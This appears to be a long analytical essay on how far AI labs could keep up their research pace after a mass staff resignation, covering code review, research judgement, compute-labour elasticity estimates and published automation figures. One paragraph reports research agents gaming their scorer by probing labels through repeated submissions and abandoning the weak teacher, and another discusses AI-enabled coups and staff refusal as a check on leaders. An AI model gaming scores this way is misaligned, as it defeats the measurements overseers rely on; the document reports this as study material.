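Agents can be better checkers than this suggests if they have to rerun each other's code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's. The agents checked claims reliably when they ran the code behind them. Nearly a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly withdrew or fixed something they had claimed before their work was published. A lab that had lost its staff could therefore automate part of the checking, though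 this would use some computing power. Replacing the people who decide what to study looks harder, because the agents had few new ideas and human operators chose the research topics.

### The queue for code review

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic even with its full staff, because there is so much more code to check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. Anthropic recognises the bottleneck as a case of Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of the engineers left and the rest reviewed code at the same rate as before, only a tenth as much code could go into use, however much Claude wrote.

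A lab could relax its requirement for human review, though. Claude already checks every proposed code change at Anthropic for defects. The company estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so Claude does notice some things that people miss, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of the faults people now catch would get past Claude. A lab that relied on automated review alone would keep merging code and find out later what the review had missed, probably through failed training runs.

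Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it is now about as good as their own, and the company expects it to be better within a year. The review queue is therefore weaker evidence for a stall than the evidence on judgement. The queue would slow a lab sharply in the first weeks after a resignation, until somebody with the authority changed the review rule.

### How many people it takes to give direction

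Even if judgement is decisive, it may not take many people to supply it. Chan and colleagues remark that progress would slow dramatically with only a tenth of the researchers, but their remark concerns today's level of automation. They also cite Anthropic's figure that, in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. At that level, a tenfold cut in researchers would remove a lot of work besides direction. The remark may therefore be true of labs in 2026 but not of a lab where AI systems complete 95% of the work this way.

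Anthropic considers a case in which setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5%, a research staff of 1,000 would spend the equivalent of 50 full-time jobs on setting direction. If 900 of them, chosen at random, resigned, the remaining 100 would have enough hours to do all of it, provided they were as good at it as the people who had done it before. If the 50 people with the best judgement resigned, the other 950 might do it badly. Labs pay a few top researchers as if they believed this. The argument from judgement is therefore a better reason to fear losing particular people than losing a large number.

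AI agents made substantial progress with little human direction in the safety project for which Anthropic's staff supplied only the problem and the scoring rules. The project tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But problems with a clear score need the least judgement along the way, and writing a good score for a vaguer problem can take most of the effort.

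A few dozen people could plausibly decide which projects get a large share of a lab's chips, since the supply of chips limits how many such projects there can be. They couldn't also make all the small decisions within those projects. If OpenAI's research organisation had a tenth of its staff and the same number of agents, each person would have 31 agents to direct instead of about three. The remaining researchers would have to leave most next steps to the agents, and the lab would waste more of its experiments. It would slow down, perhaps a good deal, but a small group of good researchers could probably keep it from stalling.

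### Whether judgement will stay with people

Anthropic answers its own objection partly by arguing that brilliant choices matter less than people suppose. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. If so, a lab could keep working for some time from the plans its researchers left behind. Yet Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and the choice gets harder as agents produce more.

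The more serious reply is that AI's judgement is improving too. On the same 129 detours, Anthropic's best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already predict which research ideas will succeed more accurately than human experts in some situations. Hall and Myers mention broader analyses of how well AI chooses experiments. According to these analyses, AI's ability to direct research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. Epoch has handed over to AI one task from its own test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

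Anthropic suggests that AI systems may learn research taste the way they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a time. Its own figures can't yet confirm this. The rise from 51% to 64% comes from moments when the researcher had gone wrong, where models could improve just by avoiding obvious mistakes. For moments when the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic has given only one figure, about 20%, with no earlier one to compare it with.

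## The view that automation makes most of the staff dispensable

People who think a lab could manage without most of its staff can accept that researchers still have better judgement than AI systems, but they think progress doesn't often depend on that judgement. Anthropic quotes Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is taking over more and more of the perspiration. On its conservative reading, AI research would keep speeding up even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each person could steer far more work than before.

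Anthropic expects a stage in which people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. A lab with thousands of employees might then seem to have far more than it needs, though Anthropic doesn't conclude that it could do without most of its employees today. The same figure can also support the opposite conclusion, because if each employee gets a hundred people's work out of AI, the lab could lose that much work with each resignation. Staff are dispensable only if those who remain can take over the agents that the others were directing, or if the agents need no direction.

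### Progress in small steps

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold speedup is a poor guide to the gains possible in real training runs, since those depend on how inefficient the starting code is. But labs constantly do this kind of work, which involves changing something, timing it and trying again.

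Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes most lab research as laborious work for small gains. Together these gains let a lab get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year, according to an estimate the newsletter attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The newsletter's example is a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current approach to AI and 200 investigate new approaches. AI systems can already do much of the coding and testing for both groups, but they rarely come up with an interesting research agenda.

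If the 800 resigned, such a lab might keep most of its speed. But if 900 people chosen at random resigned, only about 20 of the 200 would remain to look for new approaches. That loss might still take years to show, because ideas on the scale of the Transformer are rare and the lab could adopt some that others publish. The argument that most of the staff are dispensable is therefore stronger for the next year or two of progress than for the next ten years.

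### How many researchers a lab's chips could replace

The claim that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers comes from a short calculation by Chan and colleagues. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

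They took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated in October 2025 that the company could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways. The first was based on the company's chips, which could perform about 10^25 operations a day for running models. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT probably sent around 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who build the models into their own software, the total is 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

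It also converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first is based on how fast people think, which is about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used on a software task that would take a person an hour, typically between 100,000 and a million. The second method gives far fewer workers for the same number of tokens.

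| Estimate | Tokens generated per day | Tokens per human working day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from the speed of human thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Most of these chips serve customers, and a lab that used them all for research would have nothing to sell. But 1% of 20 million is 200,000, about 44 times OpenAI's 4,500 employees. That 1% would still match those employees if a day's work took 22 million tokens instead of 500,000.

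Both figures depend on a doubtful measure of a day's work. Chan and colleagues' figure assumes AI that works at expert level, and Epoch AI's covers only tasks that AI can already do. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running about three agent-workdays for each human one, far fewer than the estimated 44. Either useful agent work takes far more tokens than the estimate allows, or the lab doesn't have enough tasks that agents can do with so little human attention.

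### Agents on a problem with a clear score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) describes the safety project in which Anthropic's agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. The project studied how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

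The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A small model labelled the examples, with some mistakes, and a model about eight times its size had to learn from those labels without seeing the correct answers. Closing the whole gap meant that the larger model did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each agent proposed ideas, trained models and analysed the results in its own isolated computing environment, and shared its findings and code with the others. They needed five days and ran for a combined 800 hours, at about $22 an hour.

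The comparison is uneven because the people tuned old methods while the agents could invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents also put in about seven times as many hours. The difference in hours is only a weak objection here, though, because a lab without staff would be relying on a supply of cheap extra hours.

People chose the problem and the scoring rules, and gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But writing nine vague directions takes very little time, and when people planned the agents' work in more detail, the results got worse.

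The agents also cheated. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On a mathematics version of the task, they found that the most common answer to each problem was often right, and stopped using the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

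The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied it badly. The Sonnet 4 result matters most for a lab's pace, because a method that works only on small models doesn't improve the next product.

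A second experiment, published in August 2026, had more success with a large model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of AI models, including deception and flattery. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. With the best set, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so the true gap may be wider, but the result weakens the objection that agents' discoveries work only on small models.

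Chen and colleagues also compared agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that people had tried, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer test, one set of agents started from a researcher's idea and another set chose its own. Over 30 runs of each kind, starting from a human idea made no difference. All the agents had begun by reading the published literature, so they depended on human research, but they didn't need the people who wrote it to be on staff.

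Jack Clark of Anthropic had raised this issue after the April result, writing in *Import AI 454* (2026) that the real question was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions, since that was the only meaningful role people had played. By August they could do so within a problem that people had defined. Neither experiment tested whether agents can decide which problems deserve attention, or notice that a score has stopped measuring anything useful. Wen and colleagues expect designing such scores to become the main bottleneck in this kind of research. A lab that lost its staff could keep raising the scores they had designed, and might not discover for a while that this no longer made its models better.

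Wen and colleagues also question whether research needs taste at all, or only enough variety in what researchers try. In their experiment, each training run used a small model and took less than two hours, so agents could try nearly everything, which a lab can't do with its largest experiments.

### If the last tasks are essential

AI could do most of a lab's tasks without making most of its staff dispensable, if the lab can't do without the tasks that remain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows why, using a model in which tasks are complements. In that model, averaging automation exposure across a job's tasks overstates how many workers will be displaced, because displacement depends on where the bottlenecks are. Workers' pay can even rise under partial automation, since faster machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Pay at AI labs fits this pattern. According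 to Hyperdimensional, labs routinely offer leading researchers packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be odd if they expected to be able to replace those people soon. However, very few people get such offers, and labs may make them partly to keep those people away from rivals.

Even a lab with a very large AI workforce could slow substantially if most of its staff resigned. Suppose a lab has 20 million AI workers and 4,500 employees, or about 4,400 to one, and people still have to do 1% of the research, measured by working time. Under the harmonic average and Greenblatt's rule, the lab would keep 65% of its pace after losing 90% of its staff. If people had to do 5% of the research, it would keep 53%, almost the same share as a lab with no AI labour would keep.

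Those figures assume that AI systems can't do the human tasks. If they could do them at even a thousandth of human efficiency, and quantity made up for quality, the same lab would keep 94% of its pace at either share. With so much AI labour available, the disagreement is almost entirely about whether many poor attempts can add up to a good one. Chan and colleagues, like Tadepalli, doubt this. Their count of millions of AI workers assumes expert-level AI, so it doesn't address the question. If that means expert at everything, including judgement, research would keep its pace without the staff, whether the lab has a million AI workers or ten thousand.

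How long the last tasks stay with people also matters. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. In this model, adding AI workers would bring smaller and smaller gains if the list of human-only tasks never changed. Growth can still accelerate without limit if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

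The most striking results from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues leave out such bottlenecks. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, they calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. They also describe a simulation in which fully automating software research, with a little automation elsewhere, makes output infinite within six years. Both results use an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. At that elasticity, a lab with 30 times as much AI labour as human labour and a human-only share of 20% would keep 85% of its pace after losing 90% of its staff, compared with 56% under the harmonic average. Davidson and colleagues themselves believe that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI.

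Their finding about fast automation gives a lab some reason to expect its losses to be temporary, but a mass resignation could slow the automation itself. Somebody has to turn a task that only people can do into one that AI can learn, for example by building practice problems and reliable scores for it. If the people who did this left, the list of human-only tasks would shrink more slowly just when the lab most needed to shorten it. If agents already did most of this work, the lab could wait for its models to learn the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will limit progress.

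### Staff refusal as a check on leaders

A lab that could run without its staff would have less reason to listen to them than OpenAI's board had in 2023. Chan and colleagues write that automating key functions of the state could likewise reduce the human buy-in that someone needs to seize or consolidate power. They cite *AI-enabled coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson (one of the economists behind the growth model), Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. A ruler who gives an illegal order has always needed soldiers and officials to carry it out, and the order can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do that work, the ruler needs only the systems and the few people who control them.

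A lab's leaders might give an order to skip a safety test or to build a secret capability for a government. Engineers who know about the order can refuse, resign or tell the public. As agents take over the work, fewer people will see what the lab is doing, so staff may lose the chance to object even while the lab still depends on them enough for their objections to matter.

When staff refuse to work, they don't always restrain the person who most needs restraining. In 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in protest against the board, which was supposed to oversee the chief executive, and got him reinstated. If AI agents could have kept the company running, the outcome would have depended more on who controlled the computers.

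The staff's ability to restrain leaders by threatening to resign also depends on what the leaders believe. A chief executive who wrongly thinks agents can replace the staff will ignore the threat and discover the mistake after they leave. One who expects resignations to slow the lab by even a fifth may give in if a rival is close behind. The staff could therefore keep some influence after most of them have become dispensable, or lose it while they are still needed.

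AI systems could refuse orders too. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider several safeguards, including a requirement that the AI systems governments use follow the law. A similar rule inside a lab would partly replace staff refusal. It would stop illegal orders but not legal, reckless ones, such as an order to release a model before anyone had tested it properly.

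## The view that computing power, not labour, sets the pace

Whether a lab could carry on without staff seems to depend on whether AI labour can replace human labour. Some economists and AI researchers doubt that labour of either kind limits the pace, and think research compute is the scarce input. If they are right, a lab has more labour than its chips can keep busy, and losing people slows it less than the number of resignations suggests.

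A team might spend three days preparing each experiment and reading the results, while the experiment occupies the team's chips for three weeks. The team prepares the next experiment while the current one runs. If half the team left, the preparation and reading would take the others six days, and the chips would still never be idle. If nine-tenths left, it would take 30 days, and the team would run 70% as many experiments as before. Before the resignation, agents that did this work in an hour would not have let the team run more experiments, because the chips were already busy.

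Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Smaller experiments finish sooner, but they may miss important improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

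### Five researchers on a 900-fold increase in labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast. The copies would run on their own chips, and computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. One said that experiments already had to wait for chips.

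The researchers also estimated how long the company would need for progress that would normally take several years.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
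| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises these answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster. Even the most optimistic researcher expected far less than a 900-fold gain.

These answers can give a rough estimate of a resignation's effect if every tenfold change in labour, up or down, changes the pace by the same factor. If 900 times the labour only doubles the pace, a lab that loses nine-tenths of its labour keeps 79% of its pace. If 900 times the labour makes research 20 times faster, the lab keeps 36%. The true loss would probably be larger if experiments are the bottleneck, because cutting a normal workforce then affects the pace more than adding to an already enormous one. But the imagined workers were also faster, while a resignation reduces only the number of workers, which should make the loss smaller.

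The researchers disagreed about how much experimental design could improve. One thought that almost perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", while two others expected better design to make the experimental part of a project two to five times as fast. Even if the first is right and better judgement would add little, labour could still matter, because a lab could lose a lot if its choice of experiments got worse.

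Small experiments are a partial exception to the computing bottleneck. Writing the code for them often takes longer than running it, so more labour would produce many more of them. But one researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, now a standard part of post-training, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

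The sample was small, with five people from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before agents wrote most of the labs' code, so they may have underestimated how much of the waiting came from slow coding, or how soon faster coding would lengthen the queue for chips.

### Working out the elasticity from what labs buy

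Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied what labs did instead of asking researchers what they expected. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on a change in prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and a lab that wants the most research for its money will shift its spending in response. The size of the shift reveals how easily compute replaces labour. With σ for the elasticity of substitution, the relationship is:

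ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, the lab buys twice as much compute per employee and splits its budget between compute and staff as before. If it is 2, the lab buys four times as much compute per employee, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If it is 0.5, the lab buys only 1.4 times as much and spends a larger share on people, because extra chips are of little use without them.

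Labs bought far more compute per employee as compute became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. At that elasticity, a lab buys about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages.

The baseline treats a unit of compute in 2014 as equivalent to a unit in 2024. But an experiment that revealed something about the largest models of 2014 would reveal little about those of 2024, which are vastly bigger. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. They measure this number by research compute divided by training compute. The equation gains a term:

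ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers usually spend a larger share on something that has become more expensive only if they can't easily replace it. In this version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

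### Why neither estimate settles the matter

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about how OpenAI split its spending in 2024, and assumed from it that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity estimates if the true ratio was constant, but could make both wrong if it changed over the decade.

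The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the near-frontier version most, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes. The estimate of how labs respond to changes in that number therefore comes from data in which it is fixed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't surprising that this version explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the baseline. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

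The baseline estimate is less stable than its small margin of error suggests. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The paper describes all its checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. The near-frontier estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every reported check.

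Several simplifications probably push the baseline estimate of the elasticity upwards. Recruiting and training take time, so labs can't hire good researchers as fast as they can afford them. They therefore buy more chips per person than wages and prices alone would justify, which makes chips look like a better replacement for people than they are. Bulk discounts have a similar effect if they grew over the decade, because the price labs paid for compute would have fallen further than the rental prices in the data. The baseline also ignores better algorithms, which let labs do more with each chip. Leaving them out exaggerates the elasticity if its true value is above 1.

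All 27 observations also come from a decade in which the labs were scaling up everything at once. Chan and colleagues see the same problem in estimates of the returns to research effort, because rapid growth in computing power makes it hard to tell what better software contributed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Wu and Whitfill wrote with seven others, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

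### A figure borrowed from factories

Before 2025, people estimating how easily labour could substitute for computing power in AI research had to use a figure from another industry. They usually chose Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, a boom driven by AI labour alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

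Tom Davidson reconstructs this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives labour and compute equal weight and sets both at 1 today:

rate of improvement in methods = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

For manufacturing, Davidson sets ρ at −0.4, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.71. At that value, a lab with a fixed supply of chips could never improve its methods more than about six times as fast as today, however many brilliant AI researchers it ran. Under the other economic estimates he considers, the limit ranges from 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

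Davidson thinks that, without more equipment, extra labour could speed up AI research more than it could speed up a factory. A lab can learn from small models, stop failing experiments early and improve every part of its software, whereas a washing-machine plant can't learn much from building tiny washing machines. Economists' estimates are mostly based on changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, not a factor of thousands, and they cover the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its typical one. That would mean labour of that quality is not in surplus, even if ordinary labour is.

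Davidson's argument about experiments bears on Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. A larger workforce might have made up for the missing experiments, but that would mean labour can replace experiments.

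He also points out that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly gains workers has too few machines for them at first, but can later reorganise the work. A lab that loses its people would at first have more chips than the remaining researchers know how to use, because its methods were designed for a large staff. After some months, it could turn to methods that need many chips and few people, such as automated searches over model designs.

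Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He isn't certain that compute bottlenecks are weak, though, and gives only a 10% to 40% chance that AI labour could raise effective training compute a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware.

One reader raises another objection to the formula in the comments on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The reader imagines a single slow researcher, Bob, who has all of today's chips to himself. Applied to Bob's world, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed up progress only about fourfold. That is absurd, because today's labs are already far more than four times as fast as Bob would be.

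A defender of the formula can answer that equal weights suit today's labs but not Bob's, where labour would be very short and most of the chips idle. That seems right, and a lab that lost nearly everyone, and whose agents couldn't replace them, would become more like Bob's. The limit on how much extra labour can speed up a well-staffed lab doesn't limit how much losing labour would slow it down.

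### What each estimate means for a resignation

The elasticity determines how much the remaining tenth of a lab's labour can do with ten times as much research compute per person. The table uses Davidson's formula for the improvement in methods and the assumption from Greenblatt's rule that larger training runs account for a third of overall progress.

| Elasticity between labour and research compute | Output per remaining researcher | Improvement in methods | Research pace |
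|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, baseline) | 4.6 times as high | 46% | 64% |
| 1 (top of Davidson's range) | 3.2 times as high | 32% | 54% |
| 0.71 (manufacturing) | 2.4 times as high | 24% | 50% |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier, rounded up) | unchanged | 10% | 40% |

The loss is largest if labour and compute are strict complements, which is the assumption that seems most favourable to the compute view. In that case, extra chips are useless to the people who remain, and research on methods shrinks in step with the staff. The lab loses less if its people and chips are good substitutes. So someone who expects a small loss has to show that the lab has more labour than it needs, as well as that labour and compute are complements.

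Equal weights rule out such a surplus, because they imply that 1% more labour and 1% more compute are equally useful at the start. To show the effect of a surplus, the next table varies the starting level of labour and removes nine-tenths of it each time, with the manufacturing elasticity and the supply of chips unchanged.

| Labour before, relative to the level where it matters as much as compute | Labour after | Share of the improvement in methods that the lab keeps |
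|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 100 times | 81% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 62% |
| 10 times | the same level | 41% |
| the same level | a tenth | 24% |
| a tenth | a hundredth | 16% |

At an elasticity of 1, the lab would keep 32% in every row. If labour and compute are complements, it keeps more than that when labour is plentiful and less when labour is scarce. Automation could therefore make the compute view true without any cut in chip purchases, because as agents add labour, the lab moves up the table and losing a given percentage of its labour slows it less.

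If humans must do a large share of the work, though, a resignation can take a lab straight from a surplus of labour to a shortage, however many agents it has. Agents can prevent that shortage if they shorten the human part of each experiment. For the team with three-week experiments, cutting its own work from three days to two would let the remaining tenth of the staff do that work in 20 days, less than the three weeks each experiment takes, and keep all the chips busy.

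### How scarce labour is today

A lab's spending suggests roughly where it falls in that table. If a lab divides its research budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on people adds as much as the last dollar spent on chips, and each input's share of spending roughly equals its weight in research. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, with a central figure of about two-thirds. That leaves labour a weight of about one-third, well below the 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule. At that weight, doubling labour alone would make methods improve only 26% faster.

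If labour has a weight of one-third, a lab that lost nine-tenths of all its labour would keep 64% of its pace at an elasticity of 1, and 57% at the manufacturing figure. These losses are smaller than with equal weights but still large. At the manufacturing figure, the pace would stay above 80% only if labour's weight were about a tenth or less. At a weight of a tenth, the lab would spend nine dollars on experiments for every dollar on researchers and agents together.

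Giving labour a lower weight also reduces the estimated slowdown for a lab that already has agents. At a weight of one-third, the lab with 30 units of AI labour and a human-only share of 10% keeps 78% of its pace at an elasticity of 1 and 75% at the manufacturing figure, compared with 67% under Greenblatt's rule. The largest human-only share that limits the loss to 10% rises from 3.5% to about 4.8% at an elasticity of 1. The lab would still need to automate nearly all of its research to keep the loss that small.

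Spending is an imperfect guide because it reflects what a lab's managers believe, and they may be wrong about how much an extra researcher or chip would add. How labs use their own chips is still informative. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments were the only bottleneck, diverting chips from them to coding agents would make little sense. But that share may have started near zero, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on running AI workers for research.

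They also estimate whether AI could keep speeding up its own development if staff and chips stopped growing. They roughly calculate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by 15%. Recent gains have raised it by about 9% per point, even if Anthropic's engineers were right that Claude had made them four times as productive. This suggests that labs still depend on growth in staff and chips, and a mass resignation would interrupt the growth in staff.

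In the same calculation, staff, chips and the efficiency of algorithms all roughly triple each year. If a lab kept tripling its chips but couldn't rebuild its staff, and labour had a weight of one-third, its total research effort would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold. The improvement in its algorithms would eventually slow to match unless AI labour made up the difference. This slowdown would add to the immediate loss, because the lab would also lack the people it had planned to hire.

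Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and research compute, or, more cheaply, varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning researchers random compute budgets and testing how often methods found in small models work in large ones, though a full-scale test would need as many chips as a leading lab uses for its biggest models.

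In a note for METR, two members of Cunningham's team say they don't consider the evidence overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, whether data, experiments or the computing power for training and running models. The questions they want managers to answer are also about growth. If labour and compute are complements, a manager's answer about having twice as many researchers could be a poor guide to what would happen with a tenth as many, so a lab would have to ask separately how much a mass resignation would slow its research.

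## How much of the research AI does today

How much a lab would lose from a mass resignation depends on how much research its AI systems can already do without people, regardless of whether labour or computing power is scarcer. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in 2026, ranging from about a quarter of the work to more than four-fifths, depending on what the lab counts.

| What the lab measured | Lab and date | Result |
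|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents, compared with the working time of research staff | OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed without help, out of those given to them | OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% |
| Success at monitoring training runs | OpenAI, October 2026 | 79% |
| Success at complex coding for inference | OpenAI, October 2026 | 25% |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person stepped in at least once | OpenAI, January to July 2026 | More than half |
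| New code that Claude wrote | Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Coding sessions on the most open-ended problems that needed no correction | Anthropic, May 2026 | 76% |
| Research and development work that Claude led | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |

### Hours, spending and finished tasks at OpenAI

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run rather than how much work they do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, it includes the time of subagents, which an agent starts to do parts of its task. If three subagents each spend an hour on the same search, that counts as three hours. The ratio is a better guide to how fast the use of agents has grown, since it was below 1 until June.

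Spending has grown even faster. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, Udinmwen reports. Someone who spends four times as much on agents probably gets more done, but not four times as much, because people tend to give agents the most useful jobs first.

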